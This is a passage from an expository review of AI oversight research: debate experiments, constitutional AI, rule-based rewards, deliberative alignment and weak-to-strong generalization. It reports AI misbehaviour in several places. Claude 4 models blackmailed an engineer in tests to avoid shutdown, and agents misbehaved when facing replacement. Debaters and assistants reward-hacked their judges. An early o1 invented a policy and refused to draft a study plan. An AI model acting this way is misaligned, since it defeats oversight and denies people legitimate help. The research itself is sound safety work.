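With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, where they were right 74% of the time. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and his colleagues estimated that no one could exceed about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful official answers. Under the scoring rule, an average judge would have scored higher by tossing a coin at the start than by sitting through a consultancy, because the penalties for long sessions and confident mistakes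 outweighed the gain from extra correct answers.

The difference between the human formats was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy only in June, so the mix of participants differed between the formats. After they adjusted for who was judging, the p-value was 0.0487, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The size of the gap also depends on how often the consultant lies. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were about equally common, judges with an overall accuracy of 74% were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If consultants instead told the truth nine times in ten and judges behaved the same way, the judges would be right about 85% of the time, roughly as often as after a debate. Debate is most valuable on questions where a single expert would argue for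 something false and nobody would object.

### The weaker result with GPT-4

Debate did not make judges more accurate than consultancy did when the arguments came from GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 seldom engaged with its opponent's points and often repeated itself. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material had already appeared, compared with 3% in debates between people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. They may have found it easier to recognize a clumsy lie than to be sure that the consultant wasn't lying.

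Michael and his colleagues saw a trend in the four results. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, a weak debater, judges' accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. If that trend continued, debate would become more useful as models improved, and ordinary human feedback would become less useful. But the trend rests on only two kinds of debater, which differed in more than skill. For example, GPT-4 had been trained to be helpful and honest, which may have made it unusually bad at deception. Judges' accuracy with GPT-4 also did not differ significantly from their accuracy with people in either format.

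The judges' mistakes give some independent support to the idea that more skilful arguers would make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a more skilful consultant would probably hide it better. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater neglected important evidence, which a more skilful debater would use. In a quarter of those debates, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. However, these percentages come from only about 25 mistaken judgments in each format, and a more skilful dishonest debater would presumably also find better lies.

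The long arguments with undetectable flaws that had defeated OpenAI's team were not a serious problem here. They were less likely because a few lines of the story could usually settle a dispute. Judges began with almost no opinion about the answer, so the experiment did not test whether debate can overcome a strong prior belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied that question by measuring judges' beliefs before the debate.

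The change since 2022 has several possible explanations, because the 2023 experiment altered many things at once. Michael and his colleagues point out that debaters now had to expect another reply until the judge was convinced, and that judges could ask about anything that confused them. Judges also could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debate. This last change makes the task more like supervising a system that knows far more than its supervisor, and it gives debate more opportunity to help. The 2022 experiments remain relevant wherever a supervisor can examine the evidence directly.

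### The agenda shared by NYU and Anthropic

In a December talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) presented these experiments as part of a larger plan that he had written up with Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic. Two copies of a model would argue for opposite answers to a question, and reinforcement learning would reward each copy according to the judge's confidence in that copy's answer. The judge, usually a person, would practise on many questions with known answers and learn from each mistake.

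The plan keeps the two opposing debaters of OpenAI's 2018 proposal but changes much of the rest. The debaters argue freely instead of following a single path through a tree of arguments, and the judge considers the entire conversation. Debaters and judges work out for themselves what counts as good conduct. For example, the NYU judges were not told to rule against a debater caught lying, because an honest debater might have misread the story. They usually ruled against the debater anyway when the lie was obvious.

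The judge may also decline to give a verdict. If one debater answers every objection clearly and cooperatively but never presents a complete case, the judge should stay at 50%, even though that debater argued better. This rule is the agenda's main response to arguments whose flaw nobody can find, since it prevents a dishonest debater from winning just because the opponent missed the error. Bowman accepted that many debates would end without an answer, as long as judges were right when they chose one.

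That caution reduces what debate can achieve. The 2018 theory allows a judge to count an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it, but a judge who insists on a complete case cannot do this. Bowman acknowledged that "this approach doesn't work" if the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any human judge, and that the original proposal was designed for such cases.

In principle, a judge who demanded complete proof might not need an opposing debater. Bowman wanted both the demand for proof and the opponent, because a judge checking a single model's argument would have to reason almost infallibly. When an audience member suggested something closer to scientific peer review, in which authors defend what they actually believe, he replied that nobody can assume a model will sincerely choose the side it has the best evidence for. He compared the situation to a criminal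 trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

Even after months of practice and discussion, the careful NYU judges had been confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions. Bowman saw no easy way to remove these errors. He also did not know whether people have blind spots that no training can correct, or whether practice on questions with known answers would prepare them for much harder subjects. Experiments with *QuALITY* could not settle this, because debaters would eventually quote the whole story if the debate were long enough. His NYU group had therefore written a set of graduate-level science questions that most non-specialists could not answer correctly even with a search engine, but the models of the time were not good enough to debate them.

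### Training Claude 2 to debate

Anthropic had meanwhile begun to train models under the agenda. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described experiments with Claude 2, which the company had released that year. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The new experiments avoided these problems by having each debater write one long argument without seeing the other's, while trying to anticipate the likely objections.

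A second copy of Claude 2 judged the arguments without access to the story. For each question it assigned a raw score, called a logit, to answer A and to answer B. Ignoring an additional reward that proved unnecessary, the debaters received:

- reward for the debater defending A = logit(A) − logit(B)
- reward for the debater defending B = logit(B) − logit(A)

The two debaters' rewards always added up to zero. If the judge considered the answers equally likely, both debaters received zero. If it gave answer A a 90% chance, the debater arguing for A gained about 2.2 and the one arguing for B lost the same amount. The rewards did not depend on which answer was right, so the debaters learned only to persuade.

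The judge, by contrast, learned from the correct answers. Radhakrishnan used 1,586 two-choice questions to train both the debaters and the judge, and kept 500 others for testing. He also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without arguments, to find out how many answers a model could guess.

On the test questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. The blind judge stayed at about 67%, so the advantage from seeing the arguments grew from about six percentage points to nearly eleven. The blind judge's accuracy was well above the 50% expected from guessing, so either the wording of the answers hinted at which one was correct, or Claude 2 remembered some of the stories, which are available online. Michael and his colleagues had already cautioned that a model judge might rely on such knowledge instead of the debate.

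The debaters became more persuasive too. Radhakrishnan measured this with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another. According to Bowman's slides, the debaters improved by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 64% of debates against the untrained version. Their ratings improved further when they wrote several arguments and submitted the one that most impressed the judge.

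But Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different ratings and found that stronger debaters had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy, even with the most thoroughly trained judge. This matters because debate is supposed to become more reliable as the models improve. Radhakrishnan thought the limited ability of models at the time was the more likely explanation and did not treat the result as strong evidence against debate. The gain in accuracy came with training the judge, which required the right answers, and a real supervisor would often lack those.

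A larger problem was that the judge was much more likely to choose the wrong answer when the dishonest debater had the higher rating. Training made the judge more resistant to this effect but did not remove it. In the full method, a model debates a copy of itself. This should keep the sides roughly equal, but a model could still be better at defending false answers than true ones.

An earlier version of the experiment had shown how reward hacking could begin. While the judge remained fixed, the debater learned to defend wrong answers by first conceding that the right one might appear correct "at first glance" and then claiming that a closer look favoured its own. This formula worked on the judge regardless of the story. The debater stopped using it once the judge trained alongside it, though this again depended on known answers.

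The experiment used reinforcement learning on one of Anthropic's commercial models, but it covered only part of the agenda. It had no human judges, no replies between debaters and, for simplicity, no option to withhold a verdict. It also had no consultancy condition, so the results cannot show whether two opposing arguments helped the judge more than one would have. Radhakrishnan concluded that the method was promising enough for Anthropic to continue working on it, and that the most important next step was to test a wider range of tasks. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, two 2024 studies led by Akbir Khan and Samuel Arnesen did find a link between stronger debaters and more accurate judges, which this experiment had not.

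## Constitutional AI at Anthropic and AI feedback at Google and OpenAI

Anthropic published its constitutional AI method in December 2022. Work on constitutional AI can mean using an AI model's judgments as feedback in training, publishing a written standard for how models should behave, or training a model to reason about such a standard. Anthropic and OpenAI have published on all three. Google's 2023 study of the idea tested AI feedback without a constitution.

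### Critique, revision and comparison

Anthropic had earlier trained an assistant on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. That assistant often gave evasive replies to sensitive questions because the raters had rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain its objections. They also wanted to state its training goals in a form people could read, which is impossible with tens of thousands of separate labels.

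The first stage uses a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. For example, when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell it to identify anything harmful in that answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next they tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises the user against hacking the wifi.

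Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 such requests, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each round. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a pretrained model on the revised answers and some ordinary helpful ones. The training data did not include the critiques or the principles.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and a separate feedback model chose between them using one principle at a time, such as an instruction to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If the feedback model gave answer A an 80% chance of being better, the label was 0.8. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a preference model to predict both. The preference model then supplied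 the rewards for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

They also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before it chose. The model then assigned nearly all the probability to one option each time, and assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting each probability to between 40% and 60% largely solved the problem.

### How much the constitution contributed

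Hired workers talked with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between pairs of replies. At any given level of helpfulness, they rated the constitutional model as more harmless than a model trained on human labels for harm. The constitutional model was also almost never evasive.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of AI feedback. The workers were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless. The rival model was trained on human labels from a period when raters simply chose the more harmless reply. The constitutional model may therefore owe part of its lead to better instructions, which human raters could also have followed.

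The experiments also did not show that the contents of the constitution mattered much. Using more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores of the revised answers, though the researchers expected the extra variety to help in the second stage. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they rewrote an answer without a critique. With too much training, the assistant began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. This was a mild case of reward hacking, since the preference model evidently rewarded such reassurance whether or not it suited the conversation.

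### Google's test without a constitution

Lee and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, pointed out that Anthropic had never compared human and AI feedback directly. To do so, they kept Anthropic's practice of having an AI compare replies, along with the preference model and reinforcement learning, but dropped the constitution and the critique-and-revision stage. They also used AI to judge which replies were helpful, which Anthropic had not done.

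The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. The human labels came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 model judged pairs of answers, and a much smaller version learned from its choices. The researchers either asked the judge only which answer was better or gave it detailed guidance like that written for human raters. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

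| Human evaluators' verdict | After AI feedback | After human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the summary to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred the helpful reply to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Rated the reply harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two kinds of training directly had no clear preference. AI feedback did significantly better on harmlessness, where the starting model scored 64%. Evaluators judged only whether each reply was harmful, so an evasive reply could count as harmless. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

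Detailed guidance made little difference here too. It raised the judge's agreement with human raters from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and had mixed effects on dialogue. With the best instructions, agreement on summaries reached 78%, about the rate at which human raters agree with one another. A written standard may add little when a model can already predict which summaries most people prefer. It is more useful when a developer wants something that most people would not choose by default.

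Even when the judge was as small as the model it trained, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried removing the preference model. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities, rescaled to between −1 and 1. This simpler method raised the figure to 74%. On helpful dialogue, it worked even when the judge was an exact copy of the starting model. People could easily check all of these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about judges that cannot follow the work.

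Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later work, from 2026, that uses a small amount of good human data to correct plentiful but biased AI labels.

Before it became Google DeepMind, DeepMind had already written rules for Sparrow, its 2022 assistant. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their principles are similar to these rules, and say that DeepMind designed its rules more carefully. But DeepMind relied on people to judge whether Sparrow's replies broke a rule.

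### Rules as yes-or-no questions at OpenAI

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harm. But a company running a chatbot has to decide which requests to refuse and in what tone. Human raters also fill gaps in their instructions. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

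Their method starts from a detailed policy and breaks it into statements that are either true or false of a reply. One is that the reply contains a short apology, and another is that it criticizes the user. A language model trained only to be helpful estimates the probability that each statement is true. During reinforcement learning, these estimates are added to the ordinary reward for helpfulness:

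total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a probability from the grader, either for one statement or for a combination of them, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write several replies to the same request, some good and some deliberately bad. They adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the replies in the order the policy required. For a request the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks above one that lectures the user, and both rank above compliance. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

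Members of the team then rated the replies of three models without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused many harmless requests. The model trained with rules was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals. It led the helpful-only model, which had no safety training, by only 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The models differed more on a harder set of 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, where the helpful-only model avoided unsafe content 69.3% of the time, the rule-trained model 96.0% and the model trained on human labels 99.8%.

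The human labels may also have been a weak baseline. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the data contained too few low ratings for needless refusals. The researchers corrected the data, but a more balanced set of labels might have narrowed the gap further. The method also depends on a capable grader. OpenAI's largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and its smallest only 43.8%, and smaller graders led to more needless refusals.

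Grading against a list of written criteria has since spread beyond safety. A 2025 textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. The risk of reward hacking has spread too. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained on AI feedback alone quickly learned to exploit a weaker judge.

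### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a safety policy to the model itself, whereas the rule-based method gives the policy only to the grader. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first trains such a model for helpfulness alone. It then gives the model a request along with the relevant part of the policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out the poor results. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to check answers against the policy. No people label the answers or write example reasoning.

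In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask for a payment method that the police cannot trace. The model, o1, decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, finds that the policy forbids helping, and refuses. OpenAI contrasts this with constitutional AI. It says that there the principles shape the labels but the model trains only on the labels, which is a fair description of Anthropic's 2022 method.

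OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, a public report on the model's safety, compares o1 with the older GPT-4o. On a set of difficult requests, o1 avoided unsafe content 92% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. It also answered slightly more of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, 94% compared with 92.4%. OpenAI credits deliberative alignment with o1's ability to reason about safety policies, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method.

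A model that works from memory can also invent rules. OpenAI used an automated monitor to read about 100,000 responses from an early version of o1. In 91 of them, the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, o1 refused to draft a study plan for a university application after reasoning that doing so would be academic cheating.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

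By 2025, Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in tests with fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools.

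They looked for training that would carry over to such situations. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

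The researchers produced those explanations by adding a statement of values to the prompt, then removed the statement before training, much as OpenAI does with its policy text. But OpenAI trains on the model's chain of thought, while these explanations were part of the visible reply.

Training on examples so close to the test might teach a model only to pass it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on them, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues therefore wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on these conversations matched the best results from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit.

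Most of the benefit depended on one step, in which Claude rereads each draft reply alongside the relevant section of its constitution and then rewrites the reply. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The step closely resembles the critique and revision of 2022, but uses a much fuller document instead of one-line principles. The experiment does not separate the effect of the constitution from the effect of a second draft, because removing the step removed both.

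Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but it was incomplete, because the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Anthropic has used these techniques on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers do not expect them to prevent reward hacking when the training rewards it.

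*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, supplies some of the controlled evidence that OpenAI's comparison lacked. It tested two open Qwen models in scenarios where an AI agent learns that its company may replace it. Fine-tuning modelled on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning stage, reduced misconduct from 68% to 48% in one model and from 54% to 14% in the other. When the models were first trained on documents discussing the intended standard and the reasons for it, the rates after fine-tuning were 5% and 7%. With up to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning alone reached a similar rate on the second model. The documents may therefore matter most when good fine-tuning examples are scarce.

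### OpenAI's 2026 experiments

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported less success with a related idea. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and general reasoning, with no safety training. The documents affected answers to questions that resembled them, but made no consistent difference in realistic conversations or when the models acted as agents.

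The result does not contradict Anthropic's, because OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, not the standard its own models should meet, and Anthropic followed its documents with further safety training. OpenAI lists documents about a model's own standard among the variations still to try.

Three months later, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) reported a more successful approach in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They added a small number of realistic conversations to OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. It did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model trained with the same computing power but without those conversations. Even when all the added conversations were about health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking.

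OpenAI's "beneficial trait" training rewards good conduct directly instead of first teaching the model a document, as Anthropic's constitutional method does. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* calls the two methods fundamentally different. But OpenAI's work has the same aim as *Teaching Claude Why*, which is to find a small amount of training that improves behaviour in situations it never covered.

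### Two public standards

Bai and colleagues published their 16 principles but described them as ad hoc, and suggested that a wider group of people should rewrite them. Anthropic has since replaced them with the much longer constitution used in its 2026 experiments. OpenAI released the first version of its standard, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company describes it as its "formal framework for model behavior". It covers conflicting instructions, sensitive topics, honesty and personality. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests for how well models follow it.

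Li and colleagues see OpenAI's document as leaning more towards explicit rules and Anthropic's more towards values and judgment. To compare these approaches, they wrote three short standards around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the last added more detailed rules instead. Both additions reduced misconduct, but reasons were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify doing harm. One Qwen model twisted rules this way in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. The other did so in 6%, 2% and 0% of cases. The experiment gives some support to Anthropic's emphasis on explanation, but it tested neither company's document.

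## Weak-to-strong generalization and critic models at OpenAI

The AI feedback methods described so far depend on a judge that can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a strong model can learn from a supervisor that is often wrong. Other OpenAI teams were training models to point out errors to human reviewers and to write answers that are easier to check.

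### Training a large model on a small model's labels

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct labels. The weak supervisor then labelled the other half, making some mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. The language models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

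The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions. The floor is the weak supervisor's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when trained on correct labels. A student scores 0% if it does no better than its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as the model trained on correct labels.

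A small experiment with photographs shows how PGR is calculated. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%. A stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5%. A higher PGR does not always mean a more accurate model. Another model reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, which gave it a PGR of about 58%.

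### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

The main experiments covered three kinds of task. In the language tasks, the model answered yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a text is positive or negative. In chess, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two replies a human rater preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT.

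| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful addition | PGR with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | About 25% for the smallest supervisor and largest student | Confidence loss | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Intermediate models | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations | About 10 to 20 points higher |

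Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes. Larger students also recovered more of the gap on the language tasks, but less of it on chess puzzles, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model without any training on puzzles.

Results on the chess puzzles improved when the researchers went from the small model to the final student in several small steps instead of one large one. The small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. This "bootstrapping" is an old idea for keeping control of increasingly capable systems, in which each generation helps to supervise the next. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

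For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without using the human ratings. They hoped this would make the differences between good and bad replies more prominent in the model before it saw any weak labels. No single addition worked on all three kinds of task, and they present the additions as evidence that progress is possible, not as methods for developers to use.

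### The confidence loss

To keep the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues encouraged it to trust its own answers. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from their targets. The researchers combined two targets:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

For a question x, f(x) is the probability the student assigns to "yes", and f_w(x) is the probability the supervisor assigned. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from their target. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. The student therefore begins by learning the task from its supervisor, and its own predictions count for more as α rises.

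Using the formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance, but the student leans towards "yes". At full weight the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Training then pushes the student towards a fairly confident "yes", although the supervisor gave "no" a 70% chance.

On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting point, with GPT-4 typically recovering about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor, but the improvement is large from either figure.

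The method assumes that the student's judgment is better than the supervisor's. Small students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training, possibly because they were reinforcing their own errors. The method also uses outside information about the answers, because the researchers chose the rounding threshold t so that half of each batch of questions counted as "yes", to match datasets they had balanced in advance. This usually made little difference, but in a few cases it helped considerably. They note that this balancing is practical only with few possible answers, so the method would need changes before it could help a model learn to write programs.

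### Why the reward-modelling result mattered most

RLHF usually relies on a reward model to predict people's preferences, so the poor result on that task is directly relevant to how developers train assistants. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after moving to Anthropic, Leike (2024) said that he "really" cared about reward modelling and did not care much about the language tasks. He added that anyone who had seen only the language results would have expected the method to work much better.

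People can still usually tell whether a chatbot's reply is good, but Leike was concerned about what will happen when they become weak supervisors. If the result for small models also holds for people, RLHF will then produce models that perform well below their real ability. He called this an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models in many ways.

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues wrote in their introduction that ordinary RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". In the paper's 2024 conference version, they weakened "will likely" to "may".

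Neither version tested what happens when an assistant is trained on such a model's rewards. A reward model can predict most preferences correctly and still be open to reward hacking. Leike acknowledged in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that OpenAI had not yet studied how well these reward models would resist it.

### When the student can predict its supervisor's mistakes

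To see what might happen if future models can easily imitate human errors, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every question in the language tasks, so the student could copy it. Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

They also tried the opposite case, using a simplified student and labels with errors in random places. The student could not predict these errors, and with enough data it became much more accurate than its labels. The method's success therefore depends on both the kind and the number of mistakes a supervisor makes. Human raters make some mistakes at random, but they also share biases that a model could learn to predict.

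In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, although it may be true only of the mistakes that small models make. Students much larger than their supervisors still copied some errors. Their accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment requires the correct labels.

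The student's internal activity sometimes also contained more useful information than its answers showed. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the internal activity of large models. It was 72% accurate on the original models and 78% on models already trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. Despite their errors, the weak labels had apparently made the right distinction easier to find inside the model.

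Burns and colleagues also concede that the students' pretraining data probably included similar questions. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning, so their knowledge was fairly easy to draw out. A future model might have abilities that no person has demonstrated in writing, and those might be harder for a weak supervisor to draw out. The photograph experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students had learned from images without labels and still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap. But people can still check whether photographs have been sorted into the right categories.

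### Models that criticize summaries

OpenAI had been trying to improve supervisors' judgment directly since at least 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to find flaws in summaries, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. The same model learned to write and criticize summaries by imitating examples that people had written.

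Labellers then listed as many flaws as they could find in a set of summaries. Those who could see eight critiques from the model found about 50% more. For summaries the model had written, the critiques raised the share in which labellers found a flaw from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

To check whether people were simply accepting whatever criticism the model offered, the researchers asked some writers to produce misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to notice. Labellers identified the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The help did not make the labellers' criticisms noticeably less reliable, since the writers considered 71% of them valid with help and 73% without.

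Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could recognize a flawed answer with how well it could explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticize. But they found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to recognize them. This gap also matters for debate, because a debater that recognizes an error but cannot explain it gives the judge little help.

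### CriticGPT and the code that ChatGPT wrote

Two years later, OpenAI tried the same idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on errors in code. To obtain code with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also tried to insert bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts.

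The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these ratings through RLHF. Knowing about a specific bug made it easier for contractors to agree on which critique was better. Critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse.

CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. On errors ChatGPT made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. Those errors were generally easier to find, because a person had already found each one.

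The critic also flagged trivial problems and nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. The best compromise was to give human reviewers its critique as a draft, from which they often deleted comments and to which they occasionally added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's. McAleese and colleagues could also adjust the critic to make more or fewer comments, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

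The critic was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases concluded that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating by a similar amount only 6% of the time. Part of this difference may come from selection, because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged. Flagging those answers would still help a company that has more training data than its reviewers can check twice.

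### The inconclusive test of human judges

Finding more bugs does not guarantee better training data. In RLHF, a rater usually has to decide which of two answers is better, and a long list of real and imaginary problems might not help. McAleese and colleagues tested this in an experiment they describe in an appendix. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to choose the working one without running the code.

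Critiques of both solutions made the contractors slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. McAleese and colleagues call the results "broadly negative". Leike, who had managed the team, described the result as a resounding "maybe" and stressed how noisy such measurements are.

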